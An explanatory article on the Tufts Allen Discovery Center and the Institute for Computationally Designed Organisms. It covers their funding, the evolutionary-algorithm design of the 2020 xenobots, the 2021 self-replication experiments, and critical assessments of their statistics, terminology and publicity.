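# The Allen Discovery Center at Tufts and the Institute for Computationally Designed Organisms

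## The Tufts center and the joint institute: founders, aims and money

The Allen Discovery Center at Tufts University (the Allen center) is a biology research center in Massachusetts whose researchers study how groups of cells build and repair bodies. The biologist Michael Levin has directed it since 2016. The center and the robotics laboratory of Josh Bongard, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont, together form the Institute for Computationally Designed Organisms (ICDO). The partners are best known for xenobots, self-moving bodies less than a millimeter across that the researchers build from cells of the African clawed frog, *Xenopus laevis*. A computer program worked out the shape of some xenobots in advance, while others are undesigned balls of frog skin tissue. Much of the argument over the institute's work comes from confusing the two kinds.

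### Morphogenesis and the bioelectric code

Morphogenesis is the process by which cells arrange themselves into organs and bodies of a particular shape. Genes specify the proteins a cell can make, but no gene specifies the layout of a face, and embryos often reach the right form from an abnormal starting point. *Interdisciplinary Approach Needed to Crack Morphogenesis*, an opinion piece from the Allen center in The Scientist, gives the example of tadpoles with scrambled facial tissues, which can still grow into frogs with normal faces.

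Most biologists who study this look at chemical signals between cells, but Levin looks at electrical ones. Nerve cells communicate through rapid changes in voltage, and Levin's group has argued that many other kinds of cell also exchange electrical signals, which help to organize tissue in the embryo and maintain it in the adult. In *Tufts Receives $10 Million to Study Life Sciences*, the university's news service, Tufts Now, compared genes to a list of parts and bioelectricity to whatever coordinates the construction workers.

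Levin calls the supposed system of instructions the "morphogenetic code". *Our Research*, a page on the Allen Discovery Center's website, defines the code as the mechanisms and information structures by which networks of cells represent a target anatomy and compute what each cell must do to bring the body closer to it. This is a strong claim, because it means that a group of cells holds some record of the finished shape and works to bring the body into line with it, roughly as a thermostat does with temperature. If it is true, a researcher who could rewrite the record might get the body to grow a new eye without knowing which genes to switch on along the way.

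The evidence in 2016 was suggestive. According to Tufts Now, Levin's team had just used light to control electrical signaling among frog cells, and had prevented tumors from forming and reversed some existing ones. That result links voltage to cell behavior but does not by itself show that cells store a picture of the body. Sergei Mirkin, then chair of the Tufts biology department, told the student newspaper The Tufts Daily that Levin's view was prominent but unorthodox and "not by any means a dominant point of view in the field".

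Levin also describes living cells as "agential material", meaning building material that has capacities and goals of its own. He sets out the idea in *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman, Bongard and Levin, 2023), an essay written with the other main xenobot researchers. An engineer working with passive material has to fix every property of the product. Levin argues that an engineer working with cells can add or remove signals and leave much of the assembly to the cells. On this view, xenobots are a way to test what cells build once they are separated from the rest of the embryo.

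### Evolved robots and frog tissue

Bongard's field, evolutionary robotics, applies the logic of breeding to machines. The engineer states what a robot should do, and a program called an evolutionary algorithm searches for bodies that do it. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2020) describe the process in *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms*. The program starts with a population of random designs. A physics simulator runs each design and scores it, for example by the distance it travels. The program deletes the low scorers, replaces them with randomly altered copies of the high scorers, and runs the simulator again. After many rounds, the population contains designs that do the task well.

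Roboticists like the method mainly because it can search over a machine's shape and behavior at the same time. But the scores come from a simulation, so a winning design may fail once somebody builds it.

Bongard works on embodied cognition, the view that intelligence depends on having a body that acts in the world. His group's broader aim, according to ICDO, is to create generally intelligent machines.

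The biological half of the project starts with the animal cap, a piece of the early frog embryo that normally becomes skin and nerve tissue. Biologists have cut it out and studied it for decades. Left alone in a dish, it matures into a ball of skin covered in cilia, tiny hairs that beat in waves and push the ball through the water. In the preprint of the joint essay *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2022), Sam Kriegman points out that young tadpoles glide in the same way and at the same speed.

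The simplest xenobot, the basal xenobot, is this kind of ball, made without sculpting or computer design. Researchers carve other xenobots into shape under a microscope, sometimes copying a design produced by an evolutionary algorithm. Some also contain heart muscle, which contracts and moves the body along the bottom of the dish. The name combines *Xenopus* and "robot".

In the Scientific American video *These Researchers Used AI to Design a Completely New ‘Animal Robot’*, the four researchers recall that they began working together around 2017 on AI systems and robots that would borrow from biology. They had not planned to make robots from frog cells. Bongard and Kriegman were designing soft-bodied creatures on a computer, and Douglas Blackiston, a biologist in Levin's laboratory, noticed that they looked like things he could make from frog tissue. He had earlier grown tadpoles with eyes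 on their tails and shown that the tadpoles could see with them. Kriegman doubted that the idea would work and more or less dismissed it. Blackiston spent a week at the microscope and came back with a copy of one of Kriegman's creatures.

The group gives a different order of events in *Xenobots and computer-designed organisms*, an article for the Geneva science foundation GESDA. In this version, Blackiston made his constructs first, and what the group learned from them allowed Bongard and Kriegman to simulate such organisms. Both accounts can be true if the soft-robot simulator already existed and the researchers adapted it to frog tissue afterwards.

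### The Allen grant

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, funded the Tufts center. In its announcement of March 23, the Paul G. Allen Frontiers Group (2016) promised $10 million over four years, with a possible $20 million over eight. Allen had committed $100 million to the biosciences over a decade, and a sister center on infection opened at Stanford University at the same time. Levin told The Tufts Daily that the process began when the Frontiers Group invited him to give a talk on the most interesting new frontier in biology, and that he had no idea then that a grant might follow. The funding began on April 1, 2016.

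Tufts Now gave a different ceiling, $30 million over eight years. The Allen Institute's fact sheet on the whole program, *Allen Discovery Centers* (2018), explains the difference. A center typically received $10 million for its first four years and could receive another $10 million for the next four if partners matched that second sum. The $30 million therefore includes $10 million that would have come from partners rather than Allen.

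The center planned to spend its first four years on the basic science of bioelectric signals, with a team that included collaborators at Harvard, Princeton and elsewhere. The next four would go to applications, and Levin mentioned the development of eyes and limbs in particular. The founding aim was to control growth and form, mostly for regenerative medicine. Robots do not appear in the announcement or the center's research plan.

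The Tufts center appears to have run for only part of the second four years. The Allen Institute lists it as "Active 2016 – 2022", about two years longer than the first term and two years short of the full eight. It lists the Stanford center as active until 2021 and a later one, at the University of Washington, as still running. It gives no sum for the extra time at Tufts, and the dates could equally reflect a shortened renewal or an extension that let Levin's group finish spending the original $10 million.

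The center has continued under the Allen name, with Levin as director. On its home page, *Reading and Writing the Morphogenetic Code*, it thanks the Frontiers Group for its founding support but names no current funder. Its current source of funding is not public.

### The joint institute

ICDO is the formal name for the partnership between the Tufts biologists and the Vermont roboticists. On its home page, ICDO names Bongard and Levin as founders and describes its business as "AI-driven design of new life forms". The partners do the biology at the Allen center and the computing at Bongard's Morphology, Evolution & Cognition Laboratory, which uses the University of Vermont's supercomputers.

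No source gives a launch date for ICDO. The institute's own history begins with the first xenobot paper, published in January 2020, but its four authors listed only the University of Vermont, two units at Tufts and Harvard's Wyss Institute as their affiliations. All four listed ICDO by July 2022, when Blackiston and colleagues released their joint essay as a preprint. The institute thus seems to have taken its name from work its founders had already done. A trade article describes the 2020 paper as a collaboration with ICDO, but it probably applies the name retroactively.

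The institute is small, with four entries on its *People* page: Levin and Bongard as principal investigators, Blackiston as a team member and Kriegman as a former member. Levin described the division of labor for the 2020 work to The Tufts Daily. He set the direction of the research, and Bongard made the simulator. Kriegman, then a doctoral student at Vermont, wrote the code for the virtual evolution. Blackiston developed the laboratory protocol and built the organisms by hand. Kriegman has since become an assistant professor at Northwestern University.

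ICDO's stated aim is to lay the groundwork for a field "where life and machine intersect". Some of its goals are medical, such as regrowing limbs and delivering drugs, and others concern pollution or the repair of machines. But Kriegman wrote in the 2022 essay that xenobots "cannot solve any problems at all" yet.

ICDO also has a philosophical aim, to replace the opposition of "life vs. machine" with a more flexible vocabulary. Its founders approach this aim with different interests. Levin wants to know how cells settle on a shape, and hopes to use the answer in medicine. Bongard wants better robots, and thinks AI research went wrong when it separated minds from bodies. Xenobots are useful to both, which probably explains why the partnership has lasted, but a success for one may not be a success for the other. Levin is interested when a ball of cells does something unexpected, while a roboticist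 who had predicted its behavior in simulation could count that as a failure.

### Who paid for the research

No budget for ICDO is public. ICDO refers donors to a fundraising officer at Tufts, and the University of Vermont's charitable arm, the UVM Foundation, solicits gifts through its page *Xenobot Research*, which also lists covert surveillance as a possible use. Neither gives a figure for what the institute has raised or spent.

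More is known about the grants behind the experiments. In the published version of the joint essay, Blackiston and colleagues say that the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, sponsored the work. The money came through Lifelong Learning Machines, a DARPA program on AI systems that keep learning while in use. Bongard (2020) credited the same program in lecture slides. Blackiston and colleagues also acknowledge the Allen grant and two subawards from the National Science Foundation, one from a project on the emergent behavior of cellular systems and one from a program on soft robotics. Caroline Genco, Tufts's vice provost for research, told The Tufts Daily that her office had selected Levin's research for internal funding because it was innovative and had potential for further study.

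These acknowledgments contain no dollar amounts. The one large published figure comes from a trade publication, The Innovator, whose *Startup Of The Week* article reported that Levin and Bongard received $8.3 million in US federal money to develop large-scale manufacturing of xenobots. The article names no agency or year, and no other source confirms the sum.

### The 2025 workshop and Fauna Systems

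By 2025 the founders were trying to turn their project into a research field. The first Workshop on Computationally Designed Organisms took place at the University of Vermont in Burlington on July 14 and 15, 2025, for selected people from universities, industry and government. The organizers modeled it on the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name. They defined a computationally designed organism as one "that has been designed by AI". Basal xenobots, which came out of the same laboratories, do not meet that definition.

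Levin and Bongard are also scientific co-founders of Fauna Systems, a company in the field of AI-designed biological robots. They disclosed this in the 2023 essay, in which Blackiston and Kriegman declared no competing interests. The company's other founders are the investors Randy Castleman and Eugene Durenard. Durenard was chief executive when The Innovator profiled the company, and Naimish Patel, a technology executive, now holds the post.

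Fauna Systems said on an earlier version of its site, in *Our Mission*, that it designs and manufactures biobots, small moving constructs of living cells, for commercial uses in health, environmental cleanup and bioengineering. It listed ICDO as a partner. Durenard told The Innovator that one of the first intended products was a swarm of xenobots that would detect traces of PFAS, the long-lasting industrial pollutants, and pass the signal from one to the next. The company is more cautious on its current site. *Consider the sheepdog* compares biobots to working dogs that take directions and find their own way, and says that the company's systems "may eventually work in a similar way".

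The earlier site also described Fauna's process for designing biobots, in which a specialized large language model proposes millions of configurations for the laboratory to build and test. Kriegman and colleagues used an evolutionary algorithm and a physics simulator, not a language model, to design the xenobots they published in 2020.

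## The first computer-designed organisms, 2020

In January 2020, Kriegman and colleagues published the first xenobot paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They used an evolutionary algorithm to find bodies that would travel as far as possible and discarded the designs that were too fragile or too hard to make. They then built one of the remaining designs from frog tissue and compared its movement with the prediction. When simulated bodies behaved in ways that real tissue could not, they changed the simulation and ran the search again.

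### How the program searched

The program built its simulated bodies from small cubes called voxels. Passive voxels represented skin tissue, and contractile voxels represented heart muscle, changing volume rhythmically to move the body. Each design had to fit inside a box of 8 by 8 by 7 voxels, and each of the 448 positions could hold a passive voxel, a contractile voxel or nothing. In his doctoral thesis, *Design for an Increasingly Protean Machine*, Kriegman (2020) put the number of possible arrangements at about 5.6 × 10²¹³. Some of these are the same body in a different part of the box, but there are still too many for any computer to check.

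The program stored each body as a small network of mathematical functions, such as sines and squares, rather than as a list of cubes. It fed the coordinates of each position into the network, and the output determined whether a voxel went there and of which kind. These functions vary gradually across space, so they tend to produce regular bodies with rounded edges. This tendency happened to suit frog tissue, which rounds off sharp cuts as it heals.

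Each run began with 50 random designs. In every generation the program made an altered copy of each design, added one new random design, and cut the 101 candidates back to 50. It scored each design by the straight-line distance its center of mass had moved after 10 simulated seconds. It also favored younger lineages, those that began with a recently added random design. Without that rule, the descendants of one early success could fill the population before a better kind of body had time to improve.

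Each run lasted 1,000 generations, and the team kept the best design at the end. The team completed 100 runs from different random starts, which produced 100 winning designs from about five million simulated bodies. A single run took 18 to 22 hours on a computer with two 12-core processors. Joshua Brown wrote in the University of Vermont's magazine that the project took months of processing in total on the university's Deep Green supercomputer cluster.

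### Why the first designs failed

The first 100 winning designs were useless as plans for xenobots. The program had simulated them on dry land under normal gravity and could tune the timing of each contractile voxel separately. The bodies that scored best sent waves of contraction through themselves and bounded across the ground. Kriegman and colleagues found that they touched the ground only 52.7% of the time on average. All 100 were made entirely of muscle, even though the program was also supposed to limit muscle.

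Real xenobots cannot jump like this. They sink in water, and the ones in the experiments always kept part of their underside on the dish. No one could set the timing of each piece of heart muscle, and the researchers did not know how heart cells would coordinate their beats in a body of an unfamiliar shape.

They therefore cut the simulated gravity from 9.81 to 0.1 meters per second squared to imitate buoyancy, and applied drag to every exposed face of the body. They also slowed the simulated muscle from five beats per second to two, closer to the real tissue's rate of about one.

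The program also now assigned each position in the box a random starting point in the contraction cycle, and a design's descendants inherited the same pattern. It could no longer improve a body by coordinating its muscles, only by changing the body's shape and the placement of the muscle, so the winning designs were those that turned uncoordinated contractions into movement in one direction.

In the second set of 100 winners, average contact with the ground rose to 93.3%. These bodies covered less distance than the jumpers, but their shapes were more varied and they used passive tissue. The simulation was still inaccurate in some ways. For instance, heart muscle can only contract and relax, but the simulated voxels also swelled beyond their resting size. Kriegman kept the swelling because it produced more force, and he judged a correction unnecessary for the test that followed.

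### From 100 winners to one

The team then looked for the design most likely to work when built from tissue. It made 20 simulated copies of each winner, randomly shifted the timing of the muscle in every copy, and ranked the designs by how well their copies moved on average. Earlier work in robotics had found that designs that tolerate noise in simulation are more likely to work as physical machines.

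The team worked down this ranking, checking whether each design could be built. Blackiston assembled the organisms from layers of tissue, so the top and bottom layers each had to be a single tissue. The body could not have gaps narrower than about 100 micrometers, roughly an eighth of its length, because frog cells on either side would stick together and close them. The researchers had found this limit by cutting smaller and smaller notches in real tissue and watching which ones stayed open. They also rejected any design that was more than half muscle, because muscle burns energy quickly and they wanted to leave room for other kinds of cell in later versions.

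The 14 most robust designs all failed at least one of these checks, and 12 of them had too much muscle. The team built the fifteenth-ranked design, the winner of run 52. It was a compromise between what moved well in the simulator and what Blackiston could make.

### Building by hand

In preliminary experiments, the cilia on ordinary frog skin pushed every body through the water at unpredictable speeds and in unpredictable directions. A xenobot with cilia might therefore have moved as intended for reasons unrelated to its design. To prevent this, the team injected early embryos with messenger RNA, which carried instructions for making a protein that stopped cilia from forming. This left the heart muscle, pushing against the dish, as the only source of movement. The injection did not alter the frogs' genome.

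Blackiston cut animal caps from these embryos and took heart-forming tissue from others. He placed the heart-forming tissue between two caps and let the layers heal together for an hour. He then carved the result under a microscope with forceps and a cautery electrode, a hot wire with a tip 13 micrometers wide. A finished body contained about 5,000 cells and could move for days or weeks without food.

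The team also used a more precise method, separating the cells, pooling them and letting them clump together again in the desired arrangement. Stacking whole pieces of tissue produced about ten times as many organisms in the same time, so the team used it for the movement experiments.

The living tissue only roughly matched the shape of the design. Kriegman compared photographs of the tissue with the design from four angles. For each kind of tissue, he found the point in either image that was farthest from its nearest matching point in the other. This largest mismatch averaged 323 micrometers, or 38% of the organism's largest diameter, though most of the body could have been closer to the design. The photographed tissue had been assembled by the more precise method, and the bodies in the movement test may have matched less well.

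### The movement test

Blackiston built six organisms to the same design. The team filmed them in 27 ten-minute runs and simulated the design in 25 one-minute trials, each with different random muscle timing. It then turned the organisms upside down, filmed 22 more runs, and simulated the inverted design another 25 times.

Turning the organisms over was a sensible control. An inverted xenobot contains the same tissue as an upright one and differs only in how its shape and muscle contact the dish. If any lump of beating heart muscle would have crawled equally well, inversion should have made little difference.

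To test whether the organisms moved in the predicted direction, Kriegman divided the possible headings into four quarters, so an organism moving at random had a one-in-four chance of going the predicted way. All six went the predicted way, but he counted one as a failure because it barely moved. Five successes out of six would occur by chance less than once in 200 tries, which the paper reports as P < 0.01. Turning the organisms upside down reduced the distance they traveled in the simulation (P < 0.001) and in the dish (P < 0.0001). Only one of the six made much progress upside down, probably because its muscle lay deeper in the body than in the others.

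The figure of P < 0.0001 overstates the evidence. When testing direction, Kriegman treated the six organisms as six observations because repeated runs of one organism are not independent. When testing distance, he compared individual runs instead. Two of the organisms had only one upside-down run each, and he reused that run in every comparison. With one comparison per organism, the same statistical test could not have produced a P value below 1 in 64. The films still clearly show the effect of turning the organisms over, since five of the six more or less stopped.

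The experiment is good evidence that shape and muscle placement affected how this one design moved, but weaker evidence that the simulator was accurate. The team did not test whether the organisms moved at the predicted speed, and it counted any direction within a quarter of a circle as "the predicted direction". It also did not compare the computer's design with a random or human-drawn shape in real tissue, so it is unclear how much the search improved on guesswork there. On the project's website, Blackiston and Kriegman write that the built organism's behavior "matches the behavior predicted in simulation", which is a fair description of its direction of travel.

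### What was built and what was only simulated

Walking was one of several behaviors in the paper, and the others got much less testing in living tissue.

| Behavior | In simulation | In living tissue |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | 100 winning designs | Six organisms of one design, compared with the prediction |
| Pushing an object | Designs that evolved to push a block | No organism built to these designs, but groups of xenobots gathered loose particles |
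| Carrying an object | Designs with an internal pouch | A body with a hole, but no muscle and no cargo |
| Throwing an object | Designs with limbs, made entirely of muscle | Nothing |
| Moving in groups | Pairs that collided, circled each other and separated | Similar pairing, more pronounced in xenobots with cilia |
| Healing | Not simulated | Cuts that closed within ten minutes |

The particle experiment used 10 to 15 xenobots in a dish with a thin layer of red dye particles. After 24 hours the dye lay in piles, while dye in a dish without xenobots stayed where it was. The simulation had produced similar piles even though the program had not selected any design for gathering particles, because bodies that wander through loose particles push some of them together.

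The pouch originated by accident in designs for walking, some of which had a hole through the middle that reduced drag. The researchers realized that the hole could hold cargo. They then had the program evolve designs to move an object as far as possible, and ended a trial if the object sank into the simulated floor. The object was so light that it could touch the floor without sinking in, so the program produced bodies that dragged it along the ground. After the researchers required the body to enclose the object completely, the program evolved designs that carried it.

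No living xenobot in the study carried anything, but the group's article for GESDA lists carrying loads among the things xenobots could do.

### The sense in which AI designed them

In their abstract, Kriegman and colleagues credit the designs to "AI methods", by which they mean the evolutionary algorithm. No language model or other network trained on data chose the designs. A network of functions compactly described each body, and Kriegman compares it to genes and embryonic development rather than to a brain. The program had only the simulator's scores to guide it, with no examples of animals to imitate.

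The team also tried a method closer to how engineers train neural networks. It estimates which small changes would raise the score and adjusts the design accordingly. The resulting body traveled 4.6 body lengths per minute, more slowly than the evolved designs, and failed all three building checks. The researchers also compared the methods in a box of only eight voxels, where they could work out the best possible body themselves. The evolutionary algorithm found it for all five patterns of muscle timing. The other method found it for two, or for four when they restarted the search at intervals. The comparison was not quite even, because the team had years of experience with evolutionary algorithms and ran the alternative mostly on its default settings.

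People chose the goal and the materials, wrote the rules for what counted as buildable, and worked out why the jumping designs were unrealistic. The program had no role once an organism was alive. In a story carried by Scientific American, Kriegman described the xenobot as "almost like a wind-up toy", with no external control. Bongard called it "a living, programmable organism" in the University of Vermont's *Living robots create global media splash*. In 2020, programming a xenobot meant choosing its shape and muscle in advance, and a finished one could not take new instructions.

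The computer's main contribution was to test a huge number of bodies quickly. The group wrote in its GESDA article that building every design the algorithm explored would have taken 12 million years, but it did not explain the calculation, and the figure is hard to reproduce. The two searches for walking bodies covered about ten million designs, so 12 million years would allow more than a year for each, while building one took a few days. At four days each, building ten million one after another would take about 110,000 years. The group may have counted other searches or added time for testing, but either figure is too long for anyone to have done the search by hand.

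The slow part of making xenobots was the work at the microscope, so faster computing alone would not have produced many more of them. At a Santa Fe Institute workshop in July 2021, which Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell (2021) summarized in *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation*, Bongard said that turning designs into organisms was laborious and that many designs could not be built at all. Levin suggested getting the cells to do more of the construction themselves. In 2023 Kriegman, by then at Northwestern, unveiled a program that could design a robot in seconds, according to Northwestern University's *Instant Evolution* (2023), but that robot was not made of living tissue.

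## Swimming and self-copying xenobots, and the dispute over what they are, 2021 to 2022

The xenobots of 2020 crawled using heart muscle, and Blackiston had to build each one by hand. In March 2021, *A cellular platform for the development of synthetic living machines* (Blackiston, Lederer and colleagues, 2021) described a kind that swims and mostly forms itself. The team cut animal caps from frog embryos and left them in a dish of mild salt water. Each piece healed into a ball within about an hour and could swim after roughly four days. The team had suppressed cilia in the 2020 xenobots, but these used cilia to swim. They usually swam along a corkscrew path and lived for 10 to 14 days, until they used up the energy reserves from the egg.

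These swimmers could close a deep cut within about 15 minutes. The researchers also gave some of them a protein that glows green until light of a certain wavelength turns it red, so a researcher at the microscope could tell which xenobots had passed through that light. The University of Vermont described this as one bit of memory. It also said that robots characteristically record information and then use it to change their behavior. The xenobots recorded their exposure to the light, but this did not change how they swam.

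None of this swimming, healing or protein work needed computer design, because frog skin already does the first two and the researchers chose the protein themselves. They did use a computer in another part of the study, in which groups of the plain balls swept artificial particles into heaps as they swam. The team ran an evolutionary algorithm to look for simulated shapes that would gather more.

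### Copies from loose cells

Later that year the group replaced the artificial particles with living frog cells. In *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021) took animal caps from 30 embryos, discarded the outer layer and separated the rest into single cells. They spread about 60,000 of these cells over a dish 60 millimeters wide, put 12 adult balls in the middle and left the dish alone for 20 hours, with the microscope lamp off because its heat caused currents in the water.

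As the balls swam, they pushed some of the loose cells into heaps. The cells in each heap stuck together, and over five days a heap of at least 50 cells could grow cilia and start to swim. The researchers moved these offspring to a clean dish, let them mature, and put the 12 largest among fresh loose cells. No offspring formed in dishes of loose cells without swimmers, so the pushing was necessary.

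The group calls this kinematic self-replication, which means making copies by moving parts together rather than by growing. The mathematician John von Neumann had worked out in theory how a machine could do it, and some molecules do it inside cells. Kriegman and colleagues write that no known plant or animal reproduces this way.

Plain spherical xenobots were not very good at copying themselves. In four of five trials, they produced one generation of offspring and stopped. In the fifth, which had the densest layer of loose cells, they produced two. Each generation was smaller than the one before, until the offspring were too small to swim.

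The team then used an evolutionary algorithm to look for a better parent. The simulator put nine copies of each shape in a dish with 1,262 loose cells and counted any heap of more than 108 cells as a new swimmer. It scored the shape by

f = g + s/p

where g is the number of generations produced, s is the size of the largest heap in the last round, and p is the threshold of 108. The fraction was useful early in the search, when most shapes produced no offspring at all, because the program could still prefer a shape that built a heap of 80 cells to one that built a heap of 40.

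The search often produced a C shape, with a narrow mouth that trapped loose cells and pushed them along. Blackiston flattened young balls of cells under a light weight and carved them into this shape with a hot wire. In three trials, the C-shaped parents produced two, three and four generations. The trial that ended after two generations might have gone further, but a fungal infection left the xenobots unable to swim properly.

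The average number of generations therefore rose from 1.2 to 3, an increase of 150%, not the 250% that Kriegman and colleagues report. Eight trials are too few to establish the size of the advantage. Still, the C-shaped parents did not have an easier task, since they worked with 61 to 91 loose cells per square millimeter, while the best trial with plain balls had 150. The team tested the algorithm's shape in living tissue only against plain balls, so the comparison does not show that it was better than a shape a person might have drawn.

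The algorithm designed only the parents. Their offspring were ordinary balls, because a heap of frog cells becomes round regardless of what pushed it together. The C shape seems to have helped mainly by making the first offspring larger. Across the eight trials, the size of those offspring correlated closely with the number of generations that followed.

Some accounts report more generations. *These Robots Are Self-Replicating. Or Are They?*, an article from the Brooklyn arts center Pioneer Works, reports three for the basic xenobots and five for the C-shaped ones. These figures match the paper's maximums of two and four if the original parents count as a generation.

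### Why this is not ordinary reproduction

Unlike an animal's offspring, which grow from its own cells and inherit its genes, a xenobot's offspring contain none of its cells. Parent and offspring have similar DNA only because the researchers took the cells for both from frog embryos. For this reason, an article in The Conversation describes xenobots as replicating but not reproducing in the biologist's sense. Bongard told the radio program Science Friday that the group chose "replication" because it covers anything that makes copies of itself. Blackiston told the magazine Dazed that nothing passes from one generation to the next.

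According to Pioneer Works, John Timmer, the science editor of Ars Technica, objected that the xenobots were only gathering cells into smaller clusters, not making true copies of themselves. The C-shaped parents support his point, since none of their offspring were C-shaped. The offspring could still swim and sweep, but that ability ran out after a few generations.

Xenobots do not make the cells that go into their offspring, so researchers have to take more cells from frog embryos for every generation. Even then, the lineage ends when the offspring become too small. Levin suggested to Pioneer Works that xenobots might "make piles in perpetuity" if the team fed them. Food might keep the parents alive longer, but they would still need loose cells, and it is not clear that feeding would stop each generation from shrinking.

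William Ratcliff, an evolutionary biologist at Georgia Tech, responded to the work in a 2022 comment whose title begins *The biological robots are coming!* and goes on to say that they have been here for about 3.5 billion years. A passage republished by the Genetic Literacy Project, apparently from this comment, warns that "Darwinian systems are inherently dangerous" and says that biological machines that do one job and then expire would be more valuable. The xenobots of 2021 are not yet Darwinian systems, because natural selection requires heritable differences, and a xenobot whose shape helps it sweep well does not pass that shape on to its offspring.

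### The animal-cap objection

Many developmental biologists made a more basic complaint, mostly on social media, that xenobots were animal caps under a new name. In the 2022 joint essay, Blackiston agreed that the simplest designs are animal caps and said that researchers should label them as such. But he thought the critics had ignored the rest of the work, including the bodies with heart muscle and those he had carved or layered into chosen shapes.

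His reply works for the walking xenobots of 2020 and the C-shaped parents, but not for the plain balls, which were the first to replicate. Kriegman and colleagues call these balls "wild-type reconfigurable organisms", a name from which an outsider could not tell that they are a standard laboratory preparation.

The critics also said that biologists had known for decades that this tissue swims. Blackiston agreed, and wrote that he "would not claim to have discovered something new or unexpected in the system". He sees the group's contribution as engineering, in which the designer uses a known behavior as a component and changes it by changing the body's shape.

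In his part of the same essay, Levin does describe a discovery. He argues that skin cells form a flat barrier in the embryo because other cells instruct them to, and that without those instructions they build a "self-motile proto-organism". Blackiston's account fits swimming better, since swimming was already in the literature. Self-replication has a stronger claim to being new, although it combines two things the group already knew: the balls push particles into heaps, and separated frog cells stick together again and form ciliated skin.

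Blackiston also avoids the word "xenobot" because it is not a technical term. The group did not use it in the 2020 paper and left it out of the replication paper after hearing from biologists.

### Robot, organism or both

Some biologists object to "robot" too. Smithsonian magazine's *Tiny ‘Robots’ Made From Human Cells Show Wound-Healing Potential* includes a later remark by Jamie Davies, a developmental biologist at the University of Edinburgh, about Anthrobots, the moving clusters that Levin's laboratory grew from human airway cells. Davies said he could not see why clumps of cells with "flailing cilia" deserved to be called bots.

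Here Blackiston disagrees with the critics. He thinks that something is a robot if people designed it, it acts by itself and it does work people have specified, whatever its material. Other researchers have made robots from pine cones, oat seeds and drops of liquid. Kriegman similarly thinks that a piece of an animal is not a robot but becomes one when people combine and shape such pieces to get a behavior they want. By these standards, it is reasonable to call the walkers of 2020 robots, but the case for calling an unshaped ball of skin a robot is weak.

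Blackiston himself seems to have become more cautious about the word "robot". In the essay's preprint, he and his colleagues wrote that he preferred the term "biological robots". In the 2023 journal version, he preferred "biomachines" and wrote that the designs would come closer to being biobots as they gained the ability to sense and respond to their surroundings.

The four founding researchers also disagree about whether xenobots are organisms. Blackiston does not consider the designs organisms "by any definition". Kriegman treats "xenobot" as a synonym for "reconfigurable organism". Levin defines a xenobot as a proto-organism that frog skin cells form by default when they no longer receive signals from the rest of the embryo. This definition best fits the undesigned ball, which Blackiston would call an animal cap.

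Bongard thinks the choice between robot and organism is a mistake. He told the magazine Nautilus that xenobots are closer than metal machines to the original idea of a robot, because the robots in *Rossum's Universal Robots*, the play that introduced the word, are made of a strange biological material. In the essay he argues that scientists divide bodies from brains, and machines from their instructions, to make them easier to understand, not because nature is divided that way.

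Bongard's main example is self-replication. Von Neumann's machine follows a set of instructions, often imagined as a tape, and gives its offspring a copy. A xenobot has no separate instructions for finding loose cells and pushing them together. He writes that "the shape is the tape", meaning that a xenobot's shape determines how it moves and whether it builds offspring. This describes a single C-shaped parent well, but the comparison fails in the next generation because the offspring do not inherit that shape.

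### Intelligence and agential materials

Xenobots sometimes turn around suddenly, or keep returning to an object as if they were examining it. Kriegman warns against reading much into this, because a bundle of motors that senses nothing can do the same when it tips into a new position. The individual cells can sense things and communicate with their neighbors, but he knows of no mechanism by which a whole xenobot uses what it senses to guide its movement. He thinks its healing is also consistent with blind particles sticking together. Blackiston asked that the Pioneer Works article not use "cognitive terms" about xenobots at all.

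Levin is much more willing to use such terms, though he applies them first to cells. Cells are his main example of agential material, and he credits them with some capacity to make decisions. On this view, the researchers and the xenobots make new xenobots in the same way, by bringing cells together and leaving the cells to do the rest. In an interview with IEEE EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, Levin connected self-replication with William James's definition of intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal by different means.

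The experiments do not show that xenobots aim to copy themselves. Xenobots also push inert particles into heaps, which Kriegman and colleagues describe as a side effect of movement. Levin writes that the group has not yet made claims about how much agency xenobots have. He also accepts that, once someone has seen what the cells can do, ordinary genes and physics can explain it.

He argues instead that nobody predicted these abilities from the frog's genome. He invites other scientists to register predictions about what else such cells will do, which would be a good test if he also registered his own. If the idea of agential materials is useful to engineers, it should lead them to results they would otherwise have missed. The 2021 papers offer only modest support for that. The cells did grow their own cilia and heal without instructions, but the team got its extra generations by carving the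 parents with a hot wire, not by sending the cells a new signal.

### Publicity and promised uses

The researchers' institutions added to the confusion about what the work had shown. Bongard and Blackiston were careful to say that xenobots replicate, but the Wyss Institute headed its announcement *Team builds first living robots—that can reproduce*. Timmer partly blamed the team's loose use of words for the exaggerated headlines. According to the paper's abstract, AI can design assemblies that replicate for longer and "perform useful work" as they do so, but the useful work took place only in a simulation.

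Blackiston accepts part of this criticism. He writes that scientists who promote their own findings have a conflict of interest, and that he has fallen short himself several times. He also complains that some publications have credited xenobots with cognition, or suggested that the cells produce new behaviors spontaneously rather than because an investigator designed them to. He says the data support neither claim, and he has removed his name from several articles. But the idea of spontaneous behavior did not originate with the press, since the abstract of the replication paper, of which he is a lead author, says that this form of replication "arises spontaneously", and Levin argues much the same in the essay.

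The group has suggested many uses for xenobots. Levin's list includes treating injuries, infections and cancer inside the body, cleaning up pollution, monitoring industrial processes and shaping laboratory-grown tissue. The University of Vermont's fundraising arm adds covert surveillance. Kriegman acknowledges that he and his colleagues have promoted several of these ideas to journalists and funders, but writes that xenobots are "not yet useful" and that biological robots may never become a viable technology. The group also writes in its article for GESDA that the machines cannot yet do arbitrary practical tasks and are limited to "simple lab demonstrations".

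The 2021 experiments show how far off these uses are. To deliver a drug, a xenobot would have to find the right place and release the drug there, and Kriegman finds no sign that xenobots can steer by what they sense. It would also have to work at human body temperature, while the replication experiments ran at 14 to 20 degrees Celsius. Polluted water would be harsh on xenobots, which the team kept in clean salt water with an antibiotic. Even there, a fungus ended one of the trials. For surveillance, the color-changing protein can record a single exposure to light, but someone has to retrieve the xenobot and look at it.

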